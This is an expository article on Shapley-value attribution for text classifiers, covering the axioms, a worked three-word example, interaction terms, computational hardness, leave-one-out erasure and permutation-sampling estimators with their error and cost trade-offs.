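# Shapley-value attribution for text models: sampling estimators, KernelSHAP, and the trade-off between cost and fidelity

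## What the Shapley value of a word is

Shapley-value attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by giving each part of the input a positive or negative number, so that the numbers add up to the output. The rule for assigning them comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group of players might divide what they earn together. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953. Machine-learning researchers took it up decades later, most widely under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee coined in 2017. When the input is text, its parts are usually words or tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model splits its input into. The exact numbers are easy to define but take so much computation for anything much longer than a short sentence that people estimate them instead.

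### Words as players

In text classification, the simplest case, a classifier takes a sequence of tokens and returns one number per label, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. It predicts the label with the largest number. Feature attribution scores each token for its contribution to one of these numbers, normally the predicted label's. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) set the task up this way in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, and they point out that many commercial systems show users only the outputs. To explain such a system, a user has to submit altered versions of the text and record how the number changes.

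In game-theoretic terms, each word is a *player*, and a *coalition* is a set of words that stay in the text while the others are removed. The *value function* v(S) is the number the model returns when only the words in coalition S are present. For the text "not good film", v({good, film}) is the score without "not". Removing a word requires deciding what, if anything, to put in its place; Yang and colleagues use a padding token. The *marginal contribution* of word i to coalition S is the change in v when the word joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

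A word's marginal contribution depends on which other words are already there. "Good" raises a sentiment score on its own but may lower it after "not". The Shapley value accounts for this by averaging the word's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the other words.

Shapley had people in mind as the players. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), Shapley works through examples with landlords and peasants, and with traders who have odd gloves to match. There, v(S) is the money a coalition can secure whatever everyone else does. A word has no interests and no claim to a fair share of a sentiment score. Only the arithmetic carries over from economics to text, and game theory cannot settle whether it makes a good explanation.

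### The formula, twice

For a text of n words, the Shapley value of word i is

$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S\,\not\ni\, i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, the empty one included, and |S| is the number of words in S.

The weights look arbitrary until one thinks of building the text up a word at a time, in random order, starting from nothing. How often does word i find exactly the coalition S in place when its turn comes? The words of S can come before it in |S|! arrangements, and the remaining words can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! arrangements, out of n! orders in total. That proportion is the weight. So the same value is also a plain average over orders:

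$$\varphi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(P_i^\pi\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^\pi)\bigr]$$

where π runs over all orders of the words and $P_i^\pi$ is the set of words that come before i in the order π. Shapley preferred this version for calculation and described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

The weights give every coalition size, from 0 to n − 1, the same total weight, 1/n. In a text of 20 words, the empty coalition therefore counts for as much as all 92,378 coalitions of nine other words combined.

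### Four axioms and one solution

The usual defence of this way of averaging is a uniqueness theorem. *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods* (Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues, 2022), a review for researchers in language processing, lists four properties of the Shapley value, restated below in terms of words.

- **Efficiency.** The scores of all the words add up to v(full text) − v(no words). Mosca and colleagues illustrate this with a sentiment model and the text "Sorry! I wish that went better". The model's average output is 0.5 and its output for this text is 0.29, so the scores of the six words have to add up to −0.21.
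- **Symmetry.** If two words have the same effect on every coalition that contains neither of them, they receive the same score.
- **Dummy.** A word that never changes the output, whatever else is present, receives zero.
- **Linearity.** If the output is the sum of two outputs, each word's score is the sum of its scores for the two. Someone who averages two classifiers can average the attributions as well.

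The formula above is the only way of assigning scores that has all four properties. Shapley's original paper, *A value for n-person games* (put online by Cambridge University Press in 2009), has three axioms where modern lists have four, because its efficiency axiom includes the dummy axiom. The original efficiency axiom applies to any coalition that contains every player who affects the value, as stated in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*. The members of that coalition share the whole value, so players outside it get nothing.

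These axioms determine the value of a single game even if they are imposed only on that game, its subgames (the same game restricted to the words of some coalition), and the sums and differences of these (Neyman 1989, *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*). This answers much of the objection that the axioms constrain a rule for *all* games, while someone explaining a classifier has one model and one sentence, and hence only one game.

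The theorem determines how to divide v among the words once v is given, but it leaves the choice of v open. If two analysts fill the gaps left by missing words differently, or if one uses a probability and the other its logarithm, they define different games, each with its own unique Shapley values.

### "Not good film", worked through

Take a text of three words, "not good film", and a positive-sentiment score on which 0 is neutral. Suppose that the model returns these numbers for the eight coalitions:

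| Words present | v |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | −0.2 |
| good | 0.8 |
| film | 0 |
| not, good | −0.6 |
| not, film | −0.2 |
| good, film | 0.8 |
| not, good, film | −0.6 |

"Not" alone is slightly negative, "good" alone is strongly positive, and the two together are clearly negative. "Film" makes no difference anywhere. Three words have six orders, and in each order every word contributes the change that occurs when it enters:

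| Order of entry | not | good | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, good, film | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| not, film, good | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| good, not, film | −1.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| good, film, not | −1.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| film, not, good | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| film, good, not | −1.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| **Average** | **−0.8** | **0.2** | **0** |

In the first row, for example, adding "not" lowers the score from 0 to −0.2, adding "good" lowers it to −0.6, and adding "film" does not change it. The weighted sum over coalitions gives the same result. For "not", the empty coalition and {good, film} have weight 1/3 each, and {good} and {film} have weight 1/6 each, so the Shapley value is (−0.2 − 1.4)/3 + (−1.4 − 0.2)/6 = −0.8.

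The three values add up to −0.6, the score of the full text, as efficiency requires. "Film" is a dummy, so it gets zero. "Good" gets a mildly positive 0.2, although it never contributes that amount. It adds 0.8 when it enters before "not" and subtracts 0.4 when it enters after.

### The same game as a sum of interactions

There is another way to write the game, and it makes plain where the 0.2 comes from. Any value function with v(∅) = 0 is a sum of *interaction terms*, one for each non-empty group of words. The term for a group enters the total only when all members of the group are present. Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends; they also go by the name of Möbius coefficients. To find the term for a group T, take v(T) and subtract the terms of all the smaller groups inside it, or, in one step,

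$$m(T)=\sum_{R\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|R|}\,v(R).$$

The term for a single word is the score of that word alone, which is −0.2 for "not", 0.8 for "good" and 0 for "film". For the pair "not" and "good", the term is −0.6 − (−0.2) − 0.8 = −1.2. Every other term is zero, including the one for all three words. Each of the eight scores in the table is therefore the sum of −0.2 if "not" is present, 0.8 if "good" is present, and a further −1.2 if both are.

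The Shapley value splits each term equally among its members:

$$\varphi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{m(T)}{|T|}$$

So "not" receives −0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8, and "good" receives 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The split is equal because a term enters the total when the last member of its group enters, and across random orders each member is last equally often.

The interaction terms also give a short proof that the Shapley value is the only attribution satisfying the axioms. In a game with a single term, worth c when every word in a group T is present and zero otherwise, the words outside T are dummies and get zero. The words in T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal scores, and efficiency requires those scores to sum to c, so each word gets c/|T|. Every game is a sum of such single-term games, so by linearity a word's score is the sum of its scores in them.

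The Shapley value splits the pair's term equally between "not" and "good" because neither word contributes to that term without the other, and v contains no information about which word operates on which. An equal split may not be the right description of negation, since a linguist would say that "not" reverses "good".

### How many model calls, and whether there is a way around them

Computed from the definition, the exact values need v for every coalition, and a text of n words has 2^n coalitions. Three words need 8 model calls. Fourteen words need 2^14 = 16,384, and twenty need 2^20, about a million. At a hundred words, a modest paragraph, the count is 2^100, or roughly 10^30. (Going through the orders one by one would be worse still, since fourteen words have some 87 billion orders. A single table of 2^n calls serves for all n words.)

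Yang and colleagues ran 8,000 altered inputs per restaurant review through BERT, a 2018 language model that is small by present standards, in about 123 seconds on one A100 graphics processor. At that rate, the counts above would take about four minutes for fourteen words, four and a half hours for twenty, and more than 10^20 years for a hundred. Doubling the hardware's speed makes room for only one more word in the same time.

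Whether an algorithm can compute exact Shapley values without trying every coalition depends on the model and the value function. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that, when the input features are statistically independent, computing the exact values is as hard as computing the model's average output, for any model. When the features follow the empirical distribution of a dataset, the task is #P-hard, which places it among solution-counting problems that theorists regard as harder than NP-hard ones.

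Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that most earlier results of this kind concern one value function, which fills in missing features with values that are likely, based on the data, given the features still present. They also study simpler value functions, the simplest of which replaces each missing feature with a fixed reference value, such as a padding token in text. With this value function, Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees, and tree ensembles that predict a number.

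Marzouk and colleagues prove that, even with a single fixed replacement, the task remains co-NP-hard for recurrent networks with ReLU units, which process a sequence one symbol at a time. Their proof uses weighted majority games, in which each player has some number of votes and a coalition wins if its votes reach a quota. A player is a dummy if joining never turns a losing coalition into a winning one, and deciding whether a player is a dummy is co-NP-complete. Marzouk and colleagues show how to quickly build a recurrent network whose outputs on masked inputs reproduce any such game. Extra votes never turn a win into a loss, so no marginal contribution is negative, and a player's Shapley value is zero exactly when the player is a dummy. A fast way to compute the network's Shapley values would therefore give a fast solution to the dummy problem, and so to every problem in co-NP. They do not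 cover transformers, the architecture of current language models, but it would be surprising if those were easier.

All of this concerns the worst case. A particular trained network on a particular input may be much more regular than a network built to encode a voting puzzle, and *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) uses this regularity. Its algorithm groups the coalitions by which features they include and exclude, computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the network's output across each group, and splits the groups whose bounds are still loose. If the output is constant across a large group, one bound replaces millions of model calls. The algorithm computed exact values in 34 seconds for an image of a handwritten digit cut into 64 patches, which have 2^64 coalitions.

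The gains were smaller on tabular data. Plain enumeration worked up to 2^20 coalitions, then ran out of memory on a 48 GB GPU, while the new algorithm computed exact values for 2^25. For most of the larger datasets, up to 2^60 coalitions, it produced usefully tight bounds but no exact values within ten minutes. On three further datasets, the bounds stayed loose. Boetius and colleagues did not test the method on text models, and it needs the network's weights, which users of a commercial system do not have.

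One can also change the model instead of the algorithm. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) describes a network designed to compute exact Shapley values in a single forward pass. This is useful mainly to someone who has yet to train a model. For existing models and texts of ordinary length, the practical approach is still to estimate the values from a sample of coalitions or orders.

### Three meanings of "fidelity"

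People who ask how good the estimated values are may mean any of three different things.

*Estimation error* is the distance between the estimated and exact Shapley values for a fixed value function. Boetius and colleagues report it as the mean squared error of several estimators against exact values. Measuring it requires those exact values, so, as they complain, researchers mostly test estimators on toy networks or on models such as decision trees, where exact computation is feasible. For text, enumeration limits these tests to sentences of perhaps fourteen or twenty words, unless the players are larger units such as phrases.

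*Stability* is the agreement between two runs that differ only in the random seed, so measuring it doesn't require exact Shapley values. Yang and colleagues measure it by the rank correlation between the two lists of scores (1 for the same order, around 0 for unrelated orders) and by how many of the top five or ten tokens the lists share. An estimator with no error would be perfectly stable, but stability does not imply accuracy, since a program that scored each word by its number of letters would also give identical results every time.

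The ranking of tokens can also change between runs even when their scores barely change. In one of Yang and colleagues' settings, with only 25 sampled inputs per review, the mean squared difference between runs rounded to 0.00, while the rank correlation was 0.04. When most tokens score close to zero, tiny shifts are enough to reorder them.

*Faithfulness* is how well the scores predict what the model does when parts of the input are removed. Even exact Shapley values can be unfaithful, as "not good film" shows. Its words have exact scores of −0.8, 0.2 and 0, so a reader would expect removing "good" to lower the text's score by 0.2. Removing it instead raises the score by 0.4, from −0.6 to −0.2. Adding up the Shapley values of the words in each coalition predicts the coalition's score correctly in four of the eight cases. The other four coalitions contain just one of "not" and "good", and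 their predictions are each off by 0.6, half of the interaction term. More model calls cannot reduce these errors, because the estimation error is already zero. The three words would also get the same scores from a different model that simply added −0.8 for "not" and 0.2 for "good", without accounting for negation.

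## Removing one word at a time, and the interactions this misses (2008–2016)

Anyone who wants to know what happens to "not good film" without "good" can delete the word and run the model again. Doing this for each word in turn gives *leave-one-out* scores. Researchers also call the method erasure. The score of word i is

$$\ell_i = v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

where N is the set of all words in the text. The method needs one model call for the full text and one for each shortened text, n + 1 in total. For a sentence of twenty words that makes 21 calls, against about a million for the exact Shapley values.

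The leave-one-out score is one term in the Shapley value. It is the marginal contribution of word i to the coalition of all the other words, which has a weight of 1/n in the Shapley average for a text of n words. In a text of twenty words, the other 95% of the weight falls on smaller coalitions that leave-one-out does not evaluate. Whether they are worth the extra model calls depends on how the words interact.

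### One feature at a time, and "1 OR 1"

The idea is older than its use on neural text models. In 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko published a method that could explain the predictions of any classifier, and Lemaire and colleagues published another. According to *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010), both methods measure a feature's contribution by changing only that feature's value, averaging the model's predictions over the changed versions, and subtracting this average from the original prediction.

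For some models, changing one feature at a time is enough. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's first example is a naive Bayes classifier, which treats features as independent within each class, predicting whether a Titanic passenger survived. It estimates her chance of survival at 67%, compared with 32% for passengers in general. Only her sex raises the estimate, while being an adult and travelling third class both lower it. On a logarithmic scale, the classifier adds up one number per feature, so changing a single feature reveals its number whatever the other features are.

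Changing one feature at a time can mislead when the model does not simply add its features up. For example, (1 OR 1) equals 1. If the first value is hidden, the result is still 1, so the first value seems irrelevant, and by the same reasoning so does the second. The method therefore attributes none of the result to either value, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko rightly call an incorrect explanation.

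To fix this, Štrumbelj and Kononenko look at every subset of the features. If both values are unknown and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected result is 3/4. Knowing that either one is 1 raises it to 1, a gain of 1/4, and knowing the second as well adds nothing. The interaction terms are therefore 1/4 for each value alone and −1/4 for the pair. Splitting the pair's term equally gives each value a Shapley value of 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8.

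### Erasing words from neural networks

Six years later, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied one-at-a-time removal to neural networks for text. They erased words, hidden units and single dimensions of the word vectors (the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network).

Their score is a variant of the plain difference. Let L be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the *correct* label, so that L is zero for a perfect prediction and grows as the prediction gets worse. The importance of a word is the relative increase in L when the word disappears:

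$$\frac{L(\text{text without the word})-L(\text{text})}{L(\text{text})}$$

(The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, but the paper's tables follow this one.) A score of 1 means that erasing the word doubles L. Li and colleagues average the scores for a word that occurs in several test sentences.

They compared three networks on film reviews: a plain recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word; an LSTM, which adds gates that control what it retains; and a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the sentence in both directions. Removing a sentiment word generally had a larger effect on the more accurate networks. "Greatest" scored 0.7 in the plain network, 5.6 in the LSTM and 9.5 in the bidirectional LSTM, where "masterpiece" scored 104. Some words were exceptions, including "hated", which scored higher in the plain network than in the LSTM.

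Li and colleagues suggest that the gates help a network focus on sentiment words. Part of the gap between the networks could also come from a difference in confidence, because dividing by L inflates the scores of confident models. If the probability of the correct label falls from 0.99 to 0.90, the score is about 9.5, but a slightly larger drop, from 0.60 to 0.50, gives a score of only about 0.36.

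The negative scores are more useful because they identify words whose removal improves the model's prediction. Li and colleagues used them to find out why the bidirectional LSTM made mistakes. In "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", a review with a negative label, "revelatory" scored −0.90, so erasing it reduced L by 90%. Other words that led to mistakes were "skip" in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" and "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". In each case the model gave the word its usual value even though the context had changed it.

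Li and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted label. An exact search has to go through the combinations of words, so they trained a second network by reinforcement learning to choose which words to erase. They rewarded this network when the label changed, and rewarded it more for erasing fewer words. On hotel reviews, it tended to select phrases about the aspect in question, such as the rooms or the service. The evidence for this method is thin, since the paper illustrates it with four reviews, but by posing the problem Li and colleagues concede that removing single words can miss what a group of words does.

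### Two words, three games

Two short texts show what goes wrong. In the first, "superb, wonderful", the words are redundant because either one alone has a sentiment score of 0.9, and so do both together. In the second, "thumbs up", the words are complementary. Suppose that "thumbs" and "up" each score 0 alone and only the pair scores 0.9. The table adds a third case for comparison, in which each word simply contributes 0.45.

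| Game | v, one word | v, both words | Leave-one-out, each word | Shapley value, each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Additive | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Complementary | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

Leave-one-out gives "superb" and "wonderful" zero each, as in (1 OR 1), although nothing else in the text could make it positive. It gives "thumbs" and "up" 0.9 each, a total of 1.8 for a text that scores 0.9. Because the Shapley value satisfies efficiency and symmetry, it gives each word 0.45 in all three games.

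Leave-one-out has the same problem when there are more synonyms. If a review contains four words of praise and any one of them is enough for the full 0.9, leave-one-out gives each word zero, while the Shapley value gives each 0.225. Adding up the leave-one-out scores would wrongly suggest that the review stays just as positive with all four words removed.

### Where the two scores part

The interaction terms m(T), which add up to the text's score, explain both errors. Taking word i out of the full text deletes exactly those terms whose group contains i, and leaves the others as they were. Hence

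$$\ell_i=\sum_{T\ni i}m(T),\qquad\text{whereas}\qquad \varphi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{m(T)}{|T|}.$$

Leave-one-out assigns each term in full to every word in its group, while the Shapley value divides the term among them. For "superb, wonderful", the terms are 0.9 for each word and −0.9 for the pair, so each word's leave-one-out score is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. For "thumbs up", the only term is 0.9 for the pair, and leave-one-out counts it twice, once for each word.

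Summed over all words, leave-one-out counts a term for a group of k words k times. The total therefore misses v(N) by

$$\sum_i \ell_i - v(N)=\sum_T (|T|-1)\,m(T).$$

Single-word terms drop out of this sum, so leave-one-out and the Shapley value agree in a purely additive game, such as the naive Bayes classifier on its log scale.

"Not good film" had three non-zero terms: −0.2 for "not", 0.8 for "good" and −1.2 for the two together. Leave-one-out gives "not" a score of −0.2 − 1.2 = −1.4 and "good" a score of 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4. Their Shapley values were −0.8 and 0.2. The leave-one-out scores sum to −1.8 instead of −0.6 because this method counts the pair's term twice.

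The two methods even give "good" different signs, and both results are correct. Leave-one-out measures the word's effect in this sentence, while the Shapley value is its average effect over all orders in which the words can be added. The leave-one-out value is the one to use when deciding whether to delete "good". Dividing the output of −0.6 among the words requires Shapley values, because the leave-one-out values do not add up to it.

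If no group of three or more words has its own interaction term, a word's Shapley value is exactly halfway between its score alone and its leave-one-out score. For "good", that is (0.8 − 0.4)/2 = 0.2. Exact values for all n words then take 2n + 2 model calls, or 42 for twenty words. Real sentences may not meet this condition ("not very good" may well need a term for all three words), but the formula shows that exact Shapley values need more calls than this only because of interactions among three or more words.

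### The limit of one number per word

The Shapley value includes the effects of interactions in the word scores, but the interactions cannot be recovered from those scores, so it does not fully solve leave-one-out's problem with interactions. The Shapley column in the table lists 0.45 three times, and a reader who sees only those scores cannot tell whether the model needs both words, needs either one, or adds their effects.

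A Shapley value of zero is ambiguous too. If the term for "not" and "good" were −1.6 instead of −1.2, "good" would receive 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, the same as "film", which never changes the score. Yet "good" would still raise the score by 0.8 without "not" and lower it by 0.8 with it.

Leave-one-out separates the three games, but it gives some other games the same scores. Scores of 0.9 and 0.9 fit both "thumbs up" and two independent words that are worth 0.9 each and 1.8 together. Comparing the sum of the scores with v(N) distinguishes these two games, but in longer texts positive and negative interactions can cancel in the sum. No scheme of n numbers can distinguish all games on n words, because such a game has 2^n − 1 interaction terms that can vary freely. Later methods therefore score groups of words.

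### Evidence from trained models

Toy games prove only that leave-one-out *can* mislead, not that it does so on real models. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, studied what happens after the first word is removed. Their procedure, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the least important word and recomputes the importance of the rest, for as long as the prediction stays the same. To save time, they estimated each word's importance from the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with small changes in the word's vector. They report that this selected the same words for removal as actual leave-one-out.

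Questions about a paragraph or a picture shrank to an average of 2.3 words, and sentences in an inference task to 1.5. One model answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" correctly with 78% confidence, and gave the same answer with 91% confidence when only the word "did" was left. People's score on the questions about paragraphs fell from 81 to 32 out of 100 when they saw the reduced versions.

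The leave-one-out scores changed sharply as words were removed. In one question, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third, although only the word with the lowest score had been removed in between. Interaction terms explain this. Removing word j changes the leave-one-out score of word i by the sum of all terms that contain both. A word can have a score near zero because its terms cancel, but removing it can still eliminate large terms that contribute to other words' scores. An additive model could not produce this change in ranking, so it is direct evidence of interactions in a trained network.

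Feng and colleagues blame the model more than the method. In one example, the question is where the Broncos practised, and the paragraph also gives the Panthers' practice site. Deleting "Broncos" makes the question unanswerable, yet the model's confidence hardly changes. Leave-one-out would correctly give the word a low score, because the model was not using it. Training the model to be uncertain about reduced inputs lengthened the questions left after word removal from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. This result supports their diagnosis of overconfidence.

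Their results don't support the Shapley value either. In a twenty-word text, it gives 15% of its weight to coalitions of at most two words, and Feng and colleagues found that models can be confident on nonsensical fragments like these. Leave-one-out avoids such fragments because it removes only one word at a time.

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, kept leave-one-out but changed the value function from the model's confidence to *conformity*, the share of the most similar training examples that belong to the predicted class. Similarity is judged by the network's internal representations. In film-review sentences averaging 20.2 words, leave-one-out highlighted an average of 5.8 words using confidence, including seemingly irrelevant ones like "fiction" and "clash", and 3.7 using conformity.

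They also built 66 positive sentences with phrases such as "terribly impressive" and ranked the words from most negative to most positive. "Terribly" had an average rank of 1.7 by confidence and 7.9 by conformity. Wallace and colleagues count this in favour of conformity, because a human reader takes "terribly" as praise here. But the classifier may have treated the word as negative, in which case the confidence scores were correct. We therefore can't tell which measure describes the classifier better by checking which one agrees with human readers. The two measures are also different value functions, so they define different games.

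When a review expressed its sentiment in, say, four separate ways, leave-one-out with conformity sometimes gave no word significant importance, because the three remaining expressions were enough to support the prediction. This is the failure expected from the redundant game. Confidence was less prone to it because it responded to smaller changes. How much redundancy affects leave-one-out in practice therefore depends on how easily the chosen output saturates.

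### Why people still erase words

The method still has advantages. A paragraph of a hundred words takes only 101 model calls. There is no sampling, so two runs on a deterministic model give identical scores. Every input is the original text minus at most one word, which may be ungrammatical but is rarely far from the model's training data. Each score is also easy to understand and check, because it is the change in the model's output when that word is removed.

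Leave-one-out was still in regular use in 2026. Smetana, Neece and Khazanovich (2026), in *AISA*, use it to mark the words in construction accident reports that support a predicted injury code. They read a score near zero as a sign that the prediction did not depend on the word. This reading could fail for a report that describes the same injury twice, as it does for "superb, wonderful". *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) applies the method to text that a language model is writing, deleting one earlier word at a time to find deletions that change the most likely next word.

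Zero sampling noise does not mean that the scores survive small edits to the text. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, tested this on six models, using only the inputs and outputs that a commercial service would expose. They introduced typos, deleted or shuffled words, and paraphrased, then checked whether the top-scoring word was still the same. For BERT and its close relative RoBERTa, it changed in 47% of cases, and in about as many when the predicted label stayed put. For four larger language models the average was 12.5%, and for the largest, Llama 70B, 8.3%. (The larger models also differ from BERT in design, so size may not be the whole explanation.)

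In a smaller comparison on BERT, the top-ranked word changed in 59% of cases under leave-one-out and in 74% under LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for randomly altered copies of the text. A low rate of change does not always mean that a method is reliable, however, because Zhang and colleagues break ties in favour of the leftmost word. If a text is so redundant that no single deletion matters before or after the edit, the first word ranks top both times and the explanation counts as stable.

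With prompts of many thousands of tokens, even n + 1 calls require a lot of computation. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove that all the leave-one-out values can be estimated with a number of model evaluations that depends on the acceptable error, not on the length of the prompt. Their algorithm allows tokens to be partly deleted and expands the model's output as a series around the full prompt. The gradient gives the first-order terms, and random projections estimate the higher-order ones. The guarantee holds only if the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, which Liaw and colleagues found plausible in tests on a Llama model with a billion parameters. Because the algorithm needs the network's derivatives, people who can only send text to a commercial service still need one call per token.

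## Estimating the values by sampling word orders (2009–2014)

Leave-one-out takes little computation because it measures each word against a single coalition, the rest of the text. The Shapley value averages over all orders of the words, and twenty words have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders. A few hundred random orders can give a usable estimate of that average, just as a poll of a thousand voters can estimate the views of millions.

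The method, *permutation sampling*, has four steps:

1. Draw a random order of the words, with every order equally likely.
2. Start with no words present and add them one at a time in that order, running the model after each addition.
3. Record the change in output when each word enters.
4. Repeat with new orders, and average the recorded changes for each word.

With m sampled orders π₁, …, πₘ, the estimate for word i is

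$$\hat\varphi_i=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl[v(P_i^{\pi_j}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi_j})\bigr]$$

This is the earlier formula for the average over orders, with m random orders in place of all n!. Suppose the first two orders drawn for "not good film" are "film, good, not" and "not, good, film". The word "not" contributes −1.4 in the first and −0.2 in the second, so its estimate is −0.8, which happens to equal the exact value. If "good" had come before "not" both times, the estimate would have been −1.4.

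Irwin Mann and Shapley had sampled random orders by 1960 to estimate voting power in the US Electoral College. Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009), in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*, developed a method of this kind for cooperative games in general and analysed its complexity and statistical properties. The method estimates the values in polynomial time rather than calculating them exactly. It also works for semivalues, relatives of the Shapley value that weight coalition sizes differently. According to *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (2025), which calls the 2009 algorithm ApproShapley, most estimators based on averaging still sample marginal contributions the same way.

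### Right on average, and how far off in one run

The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it is right on average over many runs. Every order is equally likely, so a word's expected contribution in one random order equals its average contribution over all orders, which is its Shapley value. The guarantee is weak because it holds even when only one order is sampled. For "not good film", a single order gives "not" either −0.2 or −1.4, although its Shapley value is −0.8.

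The scores from each order also add up to v(all words) − v(no words), because each intermediate value of v is added in one word's score and subtracted in the next word's. Averaging over orders preserves this total, so the estimates satisfy the efficiency axiom however few orders are sampled. The individual estimates can still be inaccurate. In "not good film", whenever the estimate for "not" is 0.1 too low, the estimate for "good" is 0.1 too high.

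How large the errors are depends on how much a word's contribution varies from order to order. For "not" it is −0.2 or −1.4 with equal chance, always 0.6 away from the mean, so the standard deviation σ is 0.6. The average of m independent draws has a standard error of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m}$$

Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes (0.6/0.05)² = 144 orders, and halving it to 0.025 takes four times as many, 576. With 25 orders, the standard error is 0.12, and the estimate for "good", whose exact value is 0.2, is negative in about 5% of runs.

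Sampling makes no sense for three words, since eight model calls give the exact values. It helps with longer texts because the formula for the standard error does not include the number of words. If σ is also 0.6 in a text of twenty words, 144 orders are again enough, and they take about 2,700 model calls instead of about a million. A longer text needs more calls per order, but it needs more orders only if the contributions vary more.

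In *Estimation of the Shapley value by ergodic sampling*, Illés and Kerényi (2019) measured plain sampling as a baseline for their own method, using a voting game with 51 players of unequal weight. For the player with the most votes, the standard deviation of the estimate was 0.00086 with about 100,000 orders and 0.00029 with about a million. The standard deviation fell by a factor of 3.0, compared with the 3.2 expected from the square-root rule.

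### Counting the calls

An order of L words passes through L + 1 coalitions. The empty text and the full text are the same in every order, so m orders need m(L − 1) + 2 model calls, or roughly m times L. Yang and colleagues use 25 samples per text, the number recommended for this method in Captum, a software library for explaining neural networks. Each sample is a whole order, so 25 samples for a 150-word review take 3,727 calls.

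In principle all the model calls can run in parallel, although Yang and colleagues describe the step-by-step additions as a bottleneck. The order determines every coalition along the way, so no call depends on the result of another. Only the subtractions require the calls' results, and they take almost no time. With enough hardware, the 3,727 calls could therefore take about as long as one, though a commercial service that charges per call would still charge for all of them. Procedures that use early results to decide what to sample next have to proceed in rounds.

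### From games to classifiers

Štrumbelj and Kononenko introduced sampling for explaining classifiers in 2010, in the same paper as the (1 OR 1) example. Their value function fills in the missing features with every possible combination of values and averages the predictions, so even a single v(S) can take an exponential number of model calls, a difficulty game theorists usually do not have.

They solved this by sampling the fillers as well. To score feature i, they draw a random order and a random set of feature values. Features before i in the order keep their real values, and those after it take the random ones. The classifier makes two predictions, one with the real value of feature i and one with the random value, and the difference is one sample. The average of these differences is again unbiased, although the program never computes v(S) for any coalition.

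They also worked out how many samples guarantee a given accuracy. If the model's output lies between 0 and 1, every difference lies between −1 and 1, and its variance σ² is at most 1. In this worst case, getting 99% of the scores within 0.01 of their exact values takes about 65,000 samples per feature, regardless of the number of features. A twenty-word sentence would need 2.6 million model calls. Evaluating every coalition, with a fixed replacement for missing words, would take fewer than half as many.

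In practice the variances were much lower. Štrumbelj and Kononenko tested eight types of classifier, from decision trees to neural networks, on 23 data sets, eight of them artificial. The highest variance for any single feature was 0.44. For the most complex model, the average variance across features was 0.10 or less on 13 of the 15 non-artificial data sets. Because the required number of samples is proportional to the variance, a variance of 0.10 requires 6,500 samples instead of 65,000.

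The artificial data sets had at most eight features, so exact values were available for comparison. About a thousand samples per feature reduced the error to a reasonable level, and with more than ten thousand all the scores were very close to exact. Models that had learned little needed the fewest samples because their output hardly changes with the input. A neural network that had overfitted purely random data needed more, and its scores described the false patterns it had learned.

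Most explanations took less than a minute on a laptop. The exception was a heart-arrhythmia data set with 279 features, where explaining one prediction of a boosted naive Bayes model took more than an hour. Štrumbelj and Kononenko concluded that the method is less suitable for several hundred features, and doubted whether anyone could make sense of so many scores. This restriction is mild for tabular data but matters more for text, where a review of 279 words is ordinary.

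### More samples where the contributions vary

The sequel, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, appeared in print in 2014 and distributes the samples unevenly. A feature that never changes the output has no variance, and more than a few samples for it are wasted. The algorithm first draws a minimum number for each feature and estimates the variances. Every further sample goes to the feature where it is expected to reduce the error most. To keep the sum of squared errors small, that is the feature with the largest value of

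$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{m_i}-\frac{\sigma_i^2}{m_i+1}$$

where mᵢ is the number of samples it already has. Choosing the best next step each time also gives the best overall allocation, because each additional sample for a feature helps less than the one before.

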